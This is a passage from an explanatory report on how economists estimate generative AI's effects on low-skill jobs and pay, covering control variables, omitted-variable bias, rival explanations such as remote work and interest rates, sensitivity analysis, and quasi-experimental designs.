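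A channel is a step through which AI affects the outcome, and controlling for it removes the part of the effect that passes through it. Suppose chatbots take over a fifth of customers' calls, and call centres employ a fifth fewer agents as a result. A researcher who controls for the number of calls that still reach a person compares call centres whose agents handle the same number of calls, and which therefore employ the same number of agents. The coefficient on AI is then zero, even though AI removed a fifth of the jobs.

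Controlling for a common result of AI and another change can create a false link between the two. Suppose that half of 100 call centres install a chatbot and half lose a large client. The two events are unrelated, so 25 call centres experience both and 25 neither. The chatbot has no effect on pay, but losing a client lowers pay growth by 4 percentage points. Any call centre that experiences either event closes its night shift. Of the 75 that close it, 50 have a chatbot. Half of those 50 also lost a client, so their pay growth is 2 points lower on average. The other 25 have no chatbot and all lost a client, so their pay growth is 4 points lower. A regression that controls for night-shift closures would therefore wrongly show that chatbots raise pay growth by 2 points.

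Researchers can avoid most of these mistakes by measuring covariates before the technology could have changed them. For example, they can control for the share of graduates in an occupation in 2017, since AI may have changed that share by 2026. For this reason, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, by Dominski, Boes and Lee, controls for each occupation's workforce at the start of the comparison.

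### The controls in the payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues show most clearly how much the choice of covariates can matter. For each occupation in the ADP payroll records, they calculate the percentage change in the number of workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026. They regress this change on indicators for the five exposure groups, giving more weight to larger occupations. They run the regressions on firms that stay in the records from 2018, their main sample, and again on firms that stay from 2021. The coefficients in the table compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, so −0.179 means that employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. Standard errors are in brackets.

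| Controls | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 (0.036) | −0.193 (0.033) |
| Exposure to interest rates | −0.178 (0.041) | −0.174 (0.038) |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −0.173 (0.040) | −0.171 (0.037) |
| Remote work in practice | −0.152 (0.046) | −0.185 (0.047) |
| Share of graduates in 2017 | −0.091 (0.053) | −0.059 (0.075) |
| Interest rates, remote work in practice and graduates together | −0.080 (0.057) | −0.051 (0.075) |

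The measure of remote work in practice comes from the share of online job adverts that offer remote or hybrid work. Neither it nor interest-rate exposure changes the estimate much, but controlling for the share of graduates halves it. The omitted variable formula splits the original estimate into two parts:

−0.179 = −0.091 + (effect of graduate share × difference in graduate share)

The product in brackets must be −0.088. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't state the average graduate share in each exposure group. In the CPS data that Dominski, Boes and Lee use, 63 percent of workers in the quarter of occupations where exposure rose most have a degree, compared with 11 percent in the quarter where it rose least, a difference of 0.52. If the difference is similar in the payroll records, the effect of graduate share is −0.088 ÷ 0.52, or about −0.17. Among equally exposed occupations, those with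 10 percentage points more graduates would then have, on average, about 1.7 points less growth in jobs for people aged 22 to 25.

The formula doesn't explain why occupations with many graduates hired fewer young people. Employers may have become less keen on recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The graduate share would then be a confounder, and −0.091 would be the better estimate. Alternatively, degrees may teach written-down knowledge, which generative AI reproduces most easily. In that case, controlling for graduates would remove part of AI's effect, and −0.179 would be better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, so they treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

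They describe education in the second case as a possible channel, but a graduate share from 2017 can't strictly be one, because ChatGPT couldn't have changed it. It would instead be a second measure of exposure, perhaps capturing something about AI's abilities that the main score misses. Controlling for it would still remove part of the effect.

### Does the range hold?

The true effect lies between the two figures only if the share of graduates is the main variable missing from the simpler regression. Any other omitted factor could move both ends. The lower end is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.195 to +0.013, which includes both the upper end and zero. Among firms present since 2021, the interval runs from −0.21 to +0.09.

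Measurement error could account for some of the drop. As in the earlier example with all jobs, suppose random errors in the exposure score shrink the coefficient to 80 percent of its true size without controls, and to 60 percent once covariates explain half of the variation in measured exposure. An estimate of −0.179 would then fall to about −0.134 even if graduates had nothing to do with the drop. With these invented figures, measurement error would account for half of the drop.

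A bigger problem is that the range may describe only ADP's clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeat the comparison with the American Community Survey (ACS), the Census Bureau's annual household survey, which was available up to 2024. From 2022 to 2024, employment of the youngest workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, with an interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The gap in ADP's payroll data over the same period was 13.2 points. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 responses, since the ACS gap is 4.7 points without weights.

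The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the ACS. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did slightly worse in the payroll data but 24.5 points better in the ACS. A range from −0.091 to −0.179 is therefore more credible for office industries than for the whole economy.

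The separate check on occupations with few graduates is more useful for low-skill work. In the August 2026 version, employment fell in the most exposed of these occupations and rose in the least exposed, with the gap visible for workers up to age 30. A weak job market for graduates is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, employment fell overall and differed much less by exposure.

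The controlled estimate also depends more on low-skill jobs than it may seem. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates. The most and least exposed occupations with similar graduate shares can therefore be compared directly only among jobs with few graduates, so exposed jobs such as telephone and clerical work matter more than software development. The regression also compares the most and least exposed occupations indirectly, through the middle three fifths.

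### Rival forces and the direction of their bias

Several other forces changed low-skill jobs and pay in the same years as AI. The table shows how each would probably bias the coefficient on exposure in a regression that leaves that force out. "Down" means the coefficient is too negative, so AI looks more harmful than it is, and "up" means the reverse.

| Force | What it did to low-skill jobs | Employment coefficient | Pay coefficient |
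|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic closures and rehiring | emptied and refilled kitchens, hotels and shops | down if the comparison starts in 2020 or 2021 | down |
| Shortage of low-paid workers | raised the lowest wages | unclear | down |
| Higher minimum wages | raised pay for cashiers and cleaners | up if employers cut those jobs | down |
| Offshoring | moved call-centre work abroad | down | unclear |
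| Remote work | may have made beginners in office jobs harder to train | down | down |
| Higher interest rates | slowed hiring in offices and in construction | down across all jobs, perhaps up among low-skill jobs | same as for employment |
| Data-centre building | created work for building trades | down | down |

Most of these forces bias the pay coefficient downwards, so studies that omit them could agree with one another and all overstate the harm from AI.

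### The pandemic and trends before ChatGPT

The pandemic closed restaurants and hotels while many office workers kept working from home. Exposed jobs therefore did relatively well in 2020, and their advantage shrank as service employers hired again. In the payroll records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those points to the reversal of the pandemic gain, which was complete by November 2022. The remaining 17 points took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level.

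They argue that a pandemic boom would have stopped unwinding once exposed jobs returned to their starting level, but the decline continued for more than three years. This is a good argument against the pandemic as the only cause. It gives less support to AI, because the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. The gap fell by 13 points in the roughly 29 months before the release and by 17 in the 43 months after it, or about 0.45 and 0.40 points a month. A lasting change that began in 2020, such as remote work, could produce a similar trend.

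Including the pandemic years can also change the sign of an estimate. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* reports a negative employment coefficient after 2022 with data from 2015 to 2024. Without the pandemic years, the coefficient is 0.042 with a standard error of 0.114. Exposed occupations had gained employment in 2020 and 2021, so including those years in the comparison made later employment look like a loss.

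The placebo test by Dominski, Boes and Lee avoids such starting points. For workers under 30 without a degree, the placebo estimate is −1.34 log points per standard deviation of exposure (standard error 2.27), compared with −9.80 in the main period. The placebo interval runs from about −5.8 to +3.1. Because it excludes −9.80, the test is much stronger evidence than a placebo estimate that is merely insignificant.

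However, the placebo test compares a point before the pandemic boom with one near the end of its reversal. If exposed jobs rose and fell back in between, as they did in the payroll data, the test would show almost no effect even though those jobs were already declining in 2022.

Other data point to a decline that began in 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses state records of unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of being on benefits in 22 broad occupational groups. Workers in exposed groups usually have a much lower risk than others. That advantage grew during the pandemic, then shrank sharply from early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. In office and administrative support, the risk also began to rise before the release, then levelled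 off or fell after it.

Like the CPS unemployment rate, these records are better at detecting layoffs than reduced hiring, and young people who have never worked often don't qualify for benefits. Frank and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a continued fall in the number of young clerical workers. But they show that November 2022 is a poor dividing line, because exposed jobs were already changing by then.

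### The lowest wages rose fastest

Low-paid workers did unusually well after the pandemic. From January 2020 to September 2022, real hourly pay rose 6.4 percent at the 10th percentile but fell 0.7 percent at the median and 2.7 percent at the 90th percentile, according to NBER's *Pandemic-Related Shifts in Low Wage Labor Markets*. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, attribute this to stronger competition among employers for young workers without degrees. The gains went mainly to people who changed employers.

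Customer service representatives earn close to the median wage, and cleaners and kitchen workers earn much less. If representatives' pay had grown as fast as the median wage and cleaners' pay as fast as the 10th-percentile wage, representatives would have fallen 7 points behind by September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. This gap is larger than the 4.9 percent loss that Azar and colleagues estimate between jobs at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure.

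Azar and colleagues measure that loss from 2022, after much of the rise in pay at the bottom. But sudden changes show up late in the OEWS, so if cleaners' pay rose faster than the average for their broader occupational group, some of the increase would appear in the data only after 2022.

The direction of the bias may have changed since then. In *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, Dube finds that low-paid workers had kept most of their relative gains through November 2025, but that their real wages hardly grew that year. A study that starts in 2019 would include the whole catch-up and make exposed jobs look much worse, while one that starts in 2024 would include little of it and might even have a small bias the other way.

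Minimum wages have a similar effect on pay. Suppose a state raises its minimum from $15 to $16.50. Cashiers who earned $15 get a 10 percent raise, and call-centre agents who earned $19 get nothing. Exposure is 0.3 for cashiers and 0.7 for agents, so the slope in that state is −10 ÷ 0.4, or −25 percentage points per unit of exposure. State-by-year fixed effects don't remove this effect because both jobs are in the same state.

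A better covariate would be the share of workers in each occupation and state who earned less than the new minimum wage the year before. Researchers could also compare the slope in states that raised their minimum with that in states that didn't. Azar and colleagues can't do this with their main data, which divide occupations by industry, not by state.

If employers respond to higher minimum wages by cutting cashiers' or cleaners' jobs, the employment coefficient is biased upwards. Fewer jobs in this comparison group would make exposed occupations look better and could hide losses caused by AI.

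### Remote work and jobs that moved abroad

Remote work is the most serious rival explanation for the fall in clerical hiring because it affects nearly the same occupations as AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) find a rank correlation of 0.77 between an occupation's exposure to generative AI and the share of its adverts that offered remote or hybrid work in 2021 and 2022. They argue that remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so employers prefer experienced staff.

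The data cover 243 million new hires, mostly from online professional profiles, and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The main outcome is the share of new hires who go into junior positions. The table shows how many percentage points that share fell between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025 for each standard deviation of exposure. The regressions in the "alone" columns include only one of the two measures.

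| Exposure to | Occupations within states, alone | Occupations within states, together | Occupations within firms, alone | Occupations within firms, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Generative AI | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.59 | −0.45 |

The AI coefficient shrinks by about 70 percent when the regression includes both measures, while the coefficient on remote work shrinks by about 16 percent. The omitted variable formula explains the difference. For occupations within states, the AI figures fit together if one standard deviation more AI exposure goes with about 0.65 standard deviations more exposure to remote work:

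−1.34 ≈ −0.41 + (−1.42 × 0.65)

The same overlap fits the figures for remote work, since −1.69 ≈ −1.42 + (−0.41 × 0.65). The regression treats the two measures the same way, but the AI coefficient shrinks more when both are included because remote work has the larger coefficient.

Including scores for both remote work and AI in a regression doesn't settle which matters more. If the remote work score is more accurate than the AI score, OLS will attribute some of AI's effect to remote work. Lambert and Schindler simulate data in which only AI affects junior hiring, add random noise to the AI score, and count how often the regression wrongly attributes an effect to remote work. The share reaches 5 percent of simulations only when the noise is as large as the true variation in AI exposure, a level they consider implausible.

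Noise that large may be implausible across the whole economy, but it is less implausible among low-skill jobs, where true exposure varies little. In the earlier measurement-error example, restricting the sample to low-skill jobs made the variance of the errors equal to that of true exposure. The results also depend somewhat on the scores. Lambert and Schindler tried 24 combinations of measures, outcomes and data, and remote work had the larger coefficient in 22 of them.

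Their outcome, the junior share of hiring, is also of limited use for studying low-skill work. If a call centre hired half as many beginners and half as many experienced agents, the junior share wouldn't change, even though half of the openings would be gone. The researchers say their findings concern only the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can and still find that AI exposure predicts a smaller junior share among new hires. They attribute the difference in results to the data. The payroll study defines junior workers by age, while the profile data define them by the level of their position.

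Their most relevant check for low-skill work covers occupations that people can't do from home. In this group, the more exposed jobs, such as bank tellers, receptionists, and office and file clerks, also had slower employment growth among young workers than the less exposed ones. Remote work can't easily explain that, and neither can offshoring, because work that requires someone on the premises is hard to move abroad.

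Dominski, Boes and Lee also control for remote work, which the CPS has asked about since October 2022. Without these controls, the number of workers under 30 falls by 8.20 log points per standard deviation of exposure. Controlling for the change in each occupation's share of remote workers over the three years hardly alters the estimate, which becomes −7.60 (standard error 1.99). Controlling instead for the share at the start of the period shrinks it to −5.67 (2.69), and controlling for both shrinks it to −4.70 (2.79).

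The result that controls for the starting share of remote work deserves more weight than the one that controls for the change. AI could hardly have affected remote work by early 2023, but it may have done so by 2026. As the researchers point out, the change may therefore be partly a result of AI, and controlling for it could hide some of AI's effect. Controlling for the starting share removes about a third of the decline in young workers, and the remainder is only just statistically significant. These estimates include graduates, so the figure for young people without degrees could differ.

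Remote work may also have lowered the pay of people starting a job. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask finds that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work, but he finds no consistent negative effect in occupations exposed to AI. Researchers writing for the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, calculate that remote work can explain 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates from 2017–2019 to 2022–2024. Because that estimate covers graduates, it is weak evidence about cashiers or clerks without degrees.

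Remote work and AI may also act together. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work turned routine office tasks into digital files and messages that AI could handle. Suppose clerical jobs fall by 10 percent where an employer adopts both, and not at all where it adopts only one. Removing either would then prevent the whole loss, but a regression with a separate coefficient for each and no interaction term would still divide the 10 percent between them.

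Neither the payroll study nor the CPS study has a good covariate for offshoring. Companies were probably moving customer service work abroad before ChatGPT, which would make the employment coefficient too negative. But AI may also have made offshoring easier, for example by translating calls or drafting replies for agents who speak little English. To that extent, offshoring is one of the ways AI affects employment, and controlling for even a perfect measure of it would remove some of AI's effect along with the bias.

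### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which sells AI, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the rate rises explain most of the fall in entry-level hiring. In more than 238 million American job adverts, vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Vacancies in exposed occupations also fell more than those in other occupations in early 2020, when generative AI couldn't have been the cause.

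They also doubt that employers could have replaced workers with AI so quickly. In the payroll data, almost half of the decline in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. But at the end of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within the next six months.

Their explanation for the concentration among young workers is partly arithmetic. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it stops hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. A year later, the 25-year-olds have left the 22-to-25 group and no new 22-year-olds have joined it, so the group has shrunk by 25 percent. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use older workers as a kind of placebo, reasoning that other shocks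 to exposed occupations would affect them too. But a hiring freeze would produce this pattern whatever its cause, so the comparison cannot separate AI from other reasons for a freeze.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the rate at which young workers age out of the group hardly changed. They also find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where people start work earlier.

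Whether interest rates bias the coefficient downwards depends on which jobs are in the sample. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, which they consider the most sensitive to interest rates, compared with under 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues use estimates of occupations' sensitivity to interest rates and find that exposed jobs are generally less sensitive, because construction responds most. In a low-skill sample, higher rates would reduce work for construction labourers, who have little exposure, and could make clerks' employment look stronger by comparison.

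Controlling for interest-rate sensitivity changes the payroll estimate only from −0.179 to −0.178. But the sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. A covariate that measures a confounder badly removes only part of its bias, and one that measures the wrong thing removes none and leaves the coefficient unchanged.

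Frank and colleagues add exposure multiplied by the interest rate to their regression. Without this term, unemployment risk in exposed occupations is significantly higher after ChatGPT's release than before, but with it, the effect of the release is no longer significant. This doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because there is only one national interest rate, and it was high for most of the period after the release, so the two explanations predict nearly the same pattern. The regression can distinguish them mainly through the months in 2022 when rates were rising and ChatGPT didn't yet exist, and the later period when rates came down.

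However, the employment gap in the payroll data continued to widen after interest rates peaked. In the CPS, the estimate for all workers under 30 is −3.18 log points (standard error 2.66) in the three years to the end of 2025 and −8.16 (2.70) in the three years to early 2026. Interest rates are unlikely to explain such a late drop, but it could be partly chance because there are only two quarters of data from 2026.

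In a February reply to the interest-rate argument, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) accepts part of the objection about timing. With separate effects for each firm and month, the decline in exposed jobs becomes significant only in 2024, and other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier decline.

### AI raises pay in the comparison group

Data-centre construction is an unusual rival explanation because AI itself is the cause. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*, discussing Apollo's wage estimates, points out that demand for electricians and construction workers may have raised pay in jobs with low exposure. A regression would then show a negative coefficient on exposure even if AI had no effect on clerks, because pay had risen in the jobs they are compared with.

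The effect on low-skill pay is probably small so far. In Apollo's own data, construction labourers' real pay rose by 3.0 percent from 2022 to 2024, compared with 2.6 percent for customer service representatives. The effect can't directly explain the estimate by Azar and colleagues, because their sample doesn't include the construction industry. Researchers whose samples include construction can drop its occupations and see whether the coefficient changes.

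### How strong would a missing covariate have to be?

Researchers can control only for the other changes they have data on. Sensitivity analysis measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a result. A method by Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett expresses this strength as the robustness value, the share of the remaining variation in both exposure and the outcome that the confounder would have to explain to bring the coefficient to zero.

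f = |coefficient| ÷ (standard error × √degrees of freedom)

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

The degrees of freedom are the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients, or about 603 for the 608 occupations in the main payroll sample. For the estimate of −0.179, with a standard error of 0.036, f is about 0.20 and the robustness value is about 18 percent. Adding the graduate share to the regression lowers the robustness value to about 7 percent. Both robustness values are approximate because the method assumes a simpler kind of standard error than the payroll study uses.

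A confounder that explains 18 percent of both seems unlikely, but it doesn't need to be equally related to the two. The same method gives the bias for any combination:

bias = standard error × √(degrees of freedom × share of outcome explained × share of exposure explained ÷ (1 − share of exposure explained))

If an omitted confounder explained half of the variation in exposure, it would need to explain only 4 percent of the remaining variation in job growth to remove the whole estimate of −0.179, and only 1 percent to halve it. A confounder that closely related to exposure is plausible, since suitability for remote work accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in exposure in British data. Leaving out a covariate that strongly resembles exposure can therefore badly bias the estimate, even when the covariate has little effect on jobs.

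Lambert and Schindler apply the method to each exposure measure separately. A confounder that explained 1 to 3 percent of the variation would remove the AI coefficient, and one that explained 5 to 9 percent would remove the remote-work coefficient. The remote-work coefficient is more robust, but neither value is high. Finer data usually contain more noise, which lowers the robustness value, so these percentages aren't comparable with the 18 percent for the payroll study.

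Researchers often offer a simpler argument: they add controls, the coefficient barely moves, and they conclude that omitted factors can't matter much. Emily Oster showed that this works only if the controls also explain a good deal of the outcome. Her method compares the change in the coefficient with the change in R², the share of the outcome's variation that the regression explains. If omitted factors are as closely related to exposure as the included ones are, the corrected estimate is approximately:

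corrected = controlled − (uncontrolled − controlled) × (maximum R² − controlled R²) ÷ (controlled R² − uncontrolled R²)

In two hypothetical studies of low-skill pay, adding controls changes the slope on exposure from −14 to −13. In both, R² is 0.05 without controls and would be 0.50 if the regression included every relevant factor. The first study's controls raise R² to 0.40, so few relevant factors are missing and the corrected slope is about −12.7. The second study's controls raise it only to 0.06, so the corrected slope is −13 + 1 × 0.44 ÷ 0.01, or +31. The coefficient is equally stable in both studies, but in the second it is stable because the controls explain almost none of the variation in pay.

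In the CPS regression for workers under 30, exposure and the controls together explain 8 percent of the variation in employment growth. Much of the rest is probably sampling noise, which no covariate could explain, but nobody knows how much. Any correction that uses the maximum R² therefore relies on a guess.

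## Which research designs come closer to cause and effect?

Some researchers look for differences in AI access or use that have little to do with how jobs and pay would otherwise have changed, rather than relying on covariates. These studies come closer to showing cause and effect, but often measure something narrower than AI's effect on low-skill employment or wages.

### Support agents who got an assistant at different times

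An employer that gives some workers an AI tool before others creates something close to an experiment. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggests replies during conversations. About 1,300 of the agents had access to it, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*.

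Suppose two teams each resolve 2.0 issues an hour. One team gets the AI assistant and rises to 2.4, while the other is still waiting for it and rises to 2.1 through ordinary improvement. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 0.3 issues an hour, or 15 percent of the starting rate. This is also difference-in-differences, but the parallel-trends assumption is much easier to believe for two teams with the same job and employer than for clerks and cleaners, because interest rates, minimum wages and remote work should affect both teams about equally.

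The assumption can still fail if managers first give the tool to teams that are already improving quickly. Estimates from a staggered rollout can also be too low if researchers use the first team as the benchmark when the second team gets the tool. If the first team is still learning and rises from 2.4 to 2.6 while the second rises from 2.1 to 2.4, that comparison gives a gain of only 0.1.

In the real data, the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced and lower-skilled agents worked faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. An earlier version of the paper by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) put the average gain at 14 percent and the gain for novice and low-skilled agents at 34 percent. "Low-skilled" here refers to how an agent performs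 compared with colleagues, not to the job's entry requirements.

These results don't show what happens to jobs or wages. Suppose a novice resolves 2 issues an hour and a veteran 3. If the novice became 34 percent faster and the veteran didn't change, the veteran's lead would fall from 50 percent to 12 percent. The employer might then hire more beginners, pay veterans a smaller premium, or employ fewer people.

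The comparison also can't measure the effect of anything the company does to all its agents at once, such as freezing pay, because both teams would be affected. It doesn't cover chatbots that answer customers without an agent either. Large gains for beginners who have jobs are therefore compatible with the 23 percent fall in the number of young customer service representatives in the CPS.

### Danish workers who use chatbots and those who don't

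To study pay and hours, researchers need to know who uses AI and what those people earn. Frank and colleagues argue that separating AI's effects from those of forces that were already weakening exposed jobs requires linked data on workers, firms and actual AI adoption.

Denmark has such data. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and again in late 2024. Each survey went to 115,000 people and produced about 25,000 usable responses, which the researchers linked to government records of monthly earnings, hours and occupations. They updated the results in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), using this regression:

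outcome = worker effect + occupation-by-month effect + controls-by-month + β for each month × uses chatbots + error

The regression compares clerks who use chatbots with clerks who don't, and each β measures how much the gap between the two groups has changed since November 2022.

Chatbot users earned about 9 percent more than comparable non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots, and 4 percent more if it didn't. An OLS regression on a single month would show these premiums, but the users already had them before ChatGPT's release, and the gap hardly changed afterwards.

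The 2025 version of the study ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1 percent, and the 2026 version ruled out those larger than 2 percent. Daily users and people who already used chatbots in the 2023 survey showed no gain either. In the 2025 version, users saved about 3 percent of their time on average. The results therefore rule out employers passing on all of this saving as higher pay, though they could have passed on a part too small for the study to detect.

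The 2 percent bound comes from a regression that gives users their own time trend, because their earnings were already growing slightly faster. Such a trend can also absorb a gradual effect of AI. This partly explains why the estimated effect of chatbot use on moving into a new occupation is only 1.3 percent of a full-time job in that regression, compared with about 4 percent by December 2024 in the month-by-month version. The month-by-month version still rules out effects on earnings larger than 3 percent.

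A more basic problem is that workers choose whether to use chatbots. The worker effect doesn't remove temporary differences, such as a clerk starting to use ChatGPT because she has just taken on harder work. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore repeat the analysis using only the differences in use that come from employers' policies, and again find no effect. Within an occupation, firms' recorded characteristics explain 1.3 percent of the variation in which firms encourage chatbots, but firms that encourage them may still differ from the others in unrecorded ways.

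The evidence on low-skill work is more limited. Customer support specialists and office clerks are the closest to it among the 11 occupations, which also include lawyers, teachers and software developers. Neither shows a significant effect on earnings, but the confidence intervals for single occupations are wide. The worker-level results also leave out some of the people most likely to have been harmed, because everyone in the 2024 survey held a job in one of the 11 occupations that June. A clerk who had already lost her job and left the occupation wasn't included.

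The workplace results help with this problem, because they follow everyone employed at a workplace before ChatGPT, including people who later left. These workers' hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The share of early-career workers didn't fall by more at those workplaces either, and the estimates rule out a difference larger than a third of a percentage point. About 43 percent of workplaces encourage chatbots, so the most that adoption could explain is:

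0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

The early-career share in these occupations actually fell by about 0.6 points, so chatbot adoption at the workplace can account for less than a quarter of the fall.

This calculation assumes that jobs disappear where employers adopt AI. But if a bank replaces its outside call centre with a chatbot, the bank is the adopter and the contractor loses the jobs. If the contractor never encouraged its own staff to use AI, its losses would make adopting workplaces look better by comparison. The calculation would also miss employers who stop hiring because they expect to use AI later, as Humlum and Vestergaard point out.

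### Regions whose industries adopted AI

When researchers can't find a fair comparison between AI users and non-users, they sometimes use an instrumental variable, or instrument. This is something that changes AI adoption but is otherwise unrelated to jobs and pay.

Two studies apply the method to American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. OLS can mislead in this setting because a local boom can raise both AI adoption and employment. Suppose a boom raises AI adoption by 1 percentage point and would by itself raise the employment rate by 1 point, while the extra AI lowers the rate by half a point. The employment rate still rises by half a point, so AI appears to increase employment. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, gives this as a reason to expect OLS estimates to be biased upwards, which would hide a negative effect.

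An instrument isolates the part of adoption that doesn't come from the local boom:

effect of AI = difference in employment associated with the instrument ÷ difference in AI adoption associated with the instrument

If adoption is 2 points higher and employment is 1 point lower in places with a high value of the instrument, the estimated effect is −0.5 points of employment per point of adoption.

This calculation is valid only if the instrument shifts adoption and affects employment through no other route. Researchers can test the first condition but can't fully test the second. If 0.6 points of the employment loss came from foreign competition that hit the same places, the true effect would be −0.4 ÷ 2, or −0.2. Any such error is larger when the instrument barely shifts adoption, because the calculation then divides by a small number.

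Huang estimates each zone's AI exposure from its mix of industries. If 60 percent of a zone's workers are in an industry where 5 percent of firms use AI, and 40 percent are in one where 1 percent do, the zone's exposure is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4 percent. For the instrument, she replaces recent local employment with employment in 1990, and American adoption rates with European ones. A boom in Ohio after 2010 can't have changed Ohio's industries in 1990 and is unlikely to have affected how many German firms use AI.

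Between 2010 and 2021, one standard deviation more exposure reduced the share of working-age people with jobs by 0.976 percentage points and average annual wages by 2.34 percent. Manufacturing and low-skill services lost the most jobs, but when Huang sorts people by skill, middle-skill workers bear most of the loss. The result for low-skill services therefore doesn't mean that the least skilled workers fared worst. The wage result uses annual pay, so it could partly reflect shorter hours.

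These results are now history. They cover machine learning, image and speech recognition, language processing and self-driving warehouse vehicles, and they end before ChatGPT.

The instrument could also fail because industries that adopted AI early may have moved sales online or bought other software that replaced clerks. Places that specialised in those industries in 1990 would then have lost jobs even without AI. Huang controls for robots and Chinese imports. In the 2024 version, with these and other controls, exposure after 2010 doesn't predict employment changes between 1980 and 2010. This placebo test is useful, but it can't detect other causes of job loss that emerged after 2010.

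In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024) study 722 commuting zones from 2000 to 2020 and measure AI adoption by the growth of AI-related occupations. Their instrument combines each zone's earlier mix of industries with the national growth of AI-related occupations in each industry. They find that AI reduced employment, most among low-skill and production workers, but raised it for the highest-paid tenth of workers and in jobs that require a science or engineering degree.

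Bonfiglioli and colleagues' estimate with the instrument is more negative than their OLS estimate, as Huang's argument would predict. But an instrument that also picked up some other cause of job losses could produce the same pattern. According to Huang, the AI-related occupations are essentially all computer and mathematical occupations except actuaries, so growth in ordinary programming jobs would count as AI adoption. The estimate may therefore include some effects of software in general, even though Bonfiglioli and colleagues control for other technologies.

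### Tasks and jobs inside the same firm

A company may use AI for some tasks but not others, even within a single occupation. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, draw on these differences at publicly traded American companies.

The researchers began with the online résumés of people who build AI applications for their employers. They used a language model to extract more than a million descriptions of what the applications do, and compared the wording with O\*NET's task descriptions. They counted a task as related to an application if the two descriptions' similarity was in the top 5 percent of all pairs.

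task exposure = share of the firm's AI applications related to the task × log(1 + number of applications)

Suppose a retailer has 40 AI applications, of which 10 are related to recording complaints and 2 to taking telephone orders. The exposure score is 0.25 × log(41), or 0.93, for recording complaints and 0.05 × log(41), or 0.19, for taking telephone orders.

The researchers then measured how often job adverts from the same firm mentioned skills related to each task. Their strictest regression includes an effect for each combination of firm, occupation and year, and another for each task in each year. It therefore compares tasks within the same occupation, firm and year, after removing changes in demand for each task across all firms. A one-standard-deviation increase in a task's exposure reduced demand for the related skills by 2 percent relative to other skills.

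A fall in demand for one skill doesn't necessarily reduce employment, because workers can spend more time on other tasks. Hampole and colleagues therefore also compare whole occupations within firms. They distinguish an occupation's average exposure from how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks. For example, four tasks might have exposure scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 in one job and 0.25 each in another. Both jobs have an average exposure of 0.25, but someone in the first can move to the three unexposed tasks.

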